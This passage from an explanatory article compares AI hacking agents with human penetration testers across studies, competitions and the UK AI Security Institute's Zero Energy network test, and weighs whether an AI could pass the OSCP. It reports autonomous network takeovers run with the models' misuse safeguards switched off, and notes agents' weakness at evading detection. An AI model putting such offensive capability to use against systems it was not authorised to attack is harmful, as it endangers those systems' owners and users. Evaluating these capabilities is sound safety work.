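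Cybench scores were also a poor predictor of how the models would do on the live network. With CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 solved 35% of the Cybench tasks, well below GPT-5's 45.9%. On the live network, Claude did slightly better than GPT-5 in CyAgent, and the version of ARTEMIS that used Claude for most of the work scored 95.2. Several other models supervised that version, so its score can't be attributed to Claude alone. Still, the hands-on test did not show how an agent would do on a longer, messier job, much as general security quizzes fail to separate models that differ widely on Cybench.

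*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* lists other limitations. Ten hours is short for a job that usually takes one to two weeks. The IT staff knew about the test and let through actions they would normally have blocked, so nobody had to avoid detection. The researchers also designed a second version of their scaffold after studying how P2 had attacked this network. If a scored run used that version, ARTEMIS had help from P2's work that the other professionals didn't have.

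### Newer comparisons with people

Developers have since replaced all the models in the ARTEMIS study with much stronger ones. Comparisons with people have also become harder to interpret because many of the best professionals now work with agents.

Hack The Box, which runs hacking competitions, gave AI-assisted and human-only teams the same 36 challenges in November 2025. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* that a human team solved all 36, while the best AI-assisted team solved 32. But overall, the AI-assisted teams solved challenges at 3.2 times the rate of the human-only teams. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio was 1.69.

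In Hack The Box's 2026 competition, 17 of the top 25 teams and 33 of the top 100 used agents. Agent accounts made up 2.7% of all accounts and earned 4.6% of the points. Strong teams may have been quicker to adopt agents, and Hack The Box doesn't claim that the agents put them at the top.

A study by the security testing companies NetSPI and Synack is more like an exam. Between May and August 2026, they ran 22 combinations of model and scaffold on five web applications, two of which had weaknesses that weren't public. For comparison they had 425 assessments by 88 penetration testers in their training programme, all reviewed by instructors. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI pentesting agents still lag behind human experts*, gives these results:

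- The human testers found more of the known weaknesses than open-source agent set-ups did, by 23 percentage points on average.
- The best model in its best scaffold found 44%, against 49% for entry-level testers.
- On one public application, experts and agents each found 23 of 26 types of weakness, and together they found all 26.
- One agent that examined source code reported 87 problems where the list had 32.

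The average gap of 23 points understates what agents can do, since an organisation could use the best set-up, which was only five points behind beginners. Many of the 87 problems reported from source code were probably false alarms. At least 55 weren't on the list, though a few of those may be real weaknesses that the list left out. NetSPI and Synack also sell penetration testing by people, so they have a reason to welcome a result that favours combining people and AI.

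Companies that sell agents report better results. SecurityBrief UK's *AI agent from Tenzai ranks in top 1% of global CTFs* (2026) covers Tenzai's announcement that its agent had beaten more than 99% of human participants across several hacking competitions. EC-Council (2026), the certifier behind the CEH, announced that an agent from FireCompass had ranked among the top three US business researchers on HackerOne, where organisations invite outsiders to report weaknesses. EC-Council has invested in FireCompass. The agent worked on live systems for three months at a cost of about $5,000 a month. Leaderboard rank partly reflects how much work a participant does, which favours agents because they can work all night.

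### The newest models

Many older agents had trouble with long attacks. *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot* (Markovic, 2026) describes a review of 111 studies in which agents lost track of passwords, sessions and routes between stages. The latest models seem to have largely overcome this. On December 1, 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had taken over Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network, without human help. An earlier simulation, first completed by a model in April, used a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not deliberately include a way in.

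Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the figures:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

Repeated runs make this much firmer evidence than the single runs in the ARTEMIS study. If GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were below 78%, it would have had less than a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. But all 12 runs were on the same network, so they don't show how often it would succeed on others. A June 2026 test used 19 models and 300 separate servers, and the best success rate was 69.3%, according to Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026). With that many targets, luck in the choice of tasks matters far less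 than on an exam with six machines, but breaking into a single server is a shorter task than taking over a network.

The Zero Energy result also supports the lesson from Cybench. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, compared GPT-6 Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on individual tasks. On tasks that simulate network attacks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 100% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 94%. On Zero Energy, GPT-6 Astra solved every completed run and GPT-5.6 Sol solved none. The two organisations may have used different scaffolds, but small differences on single steps can also add up. If an attack had 30 independent steps, a model that succeeded at each one 94% of the time would complete the attack only about 16% of the time. Both models also scored close to the maximum on Irregular's network tasks, which left little room to measure a difference between them.

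Zero Energy was easier than a real company network in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against cyber misuse, so members of the public wouldn't get the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start and that no security team was watching. The lack of defenders may matter a good deal, because Irregular found almost no progress in avoiding detection, where GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%. GPT-6 Astra also failed against Irregular's fully hardened targets.

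### Has an AI passed a practical exam?

No AI agent seems to have taken the OSCP or any other supervised practical exam in a published test. OffSec bans chatbots, so an agent could take the real exam only with the company's permission. GPT-3.5's supposed perfect score came from multiple-choice questions. CREST, whose exams for individuals include practical tasks, has begun accrediting AI-enabled penetration testing. *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the first ten accreditations went to companies that provide such tests, so they don't mean that a model has passed an exam.

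The NetSPI and Synack study comes closest, since it scored agents against people's work in a training programme. Based on its results, GPT-6.2 Astra could probably break into enough OSCP machines to pass. Its median time on Zero Energy, a hardened network with no planted way in, was well within the exam's time limit. It would also have to write the report OffSec requires, and solving Zero Energy is no evidence that it could.
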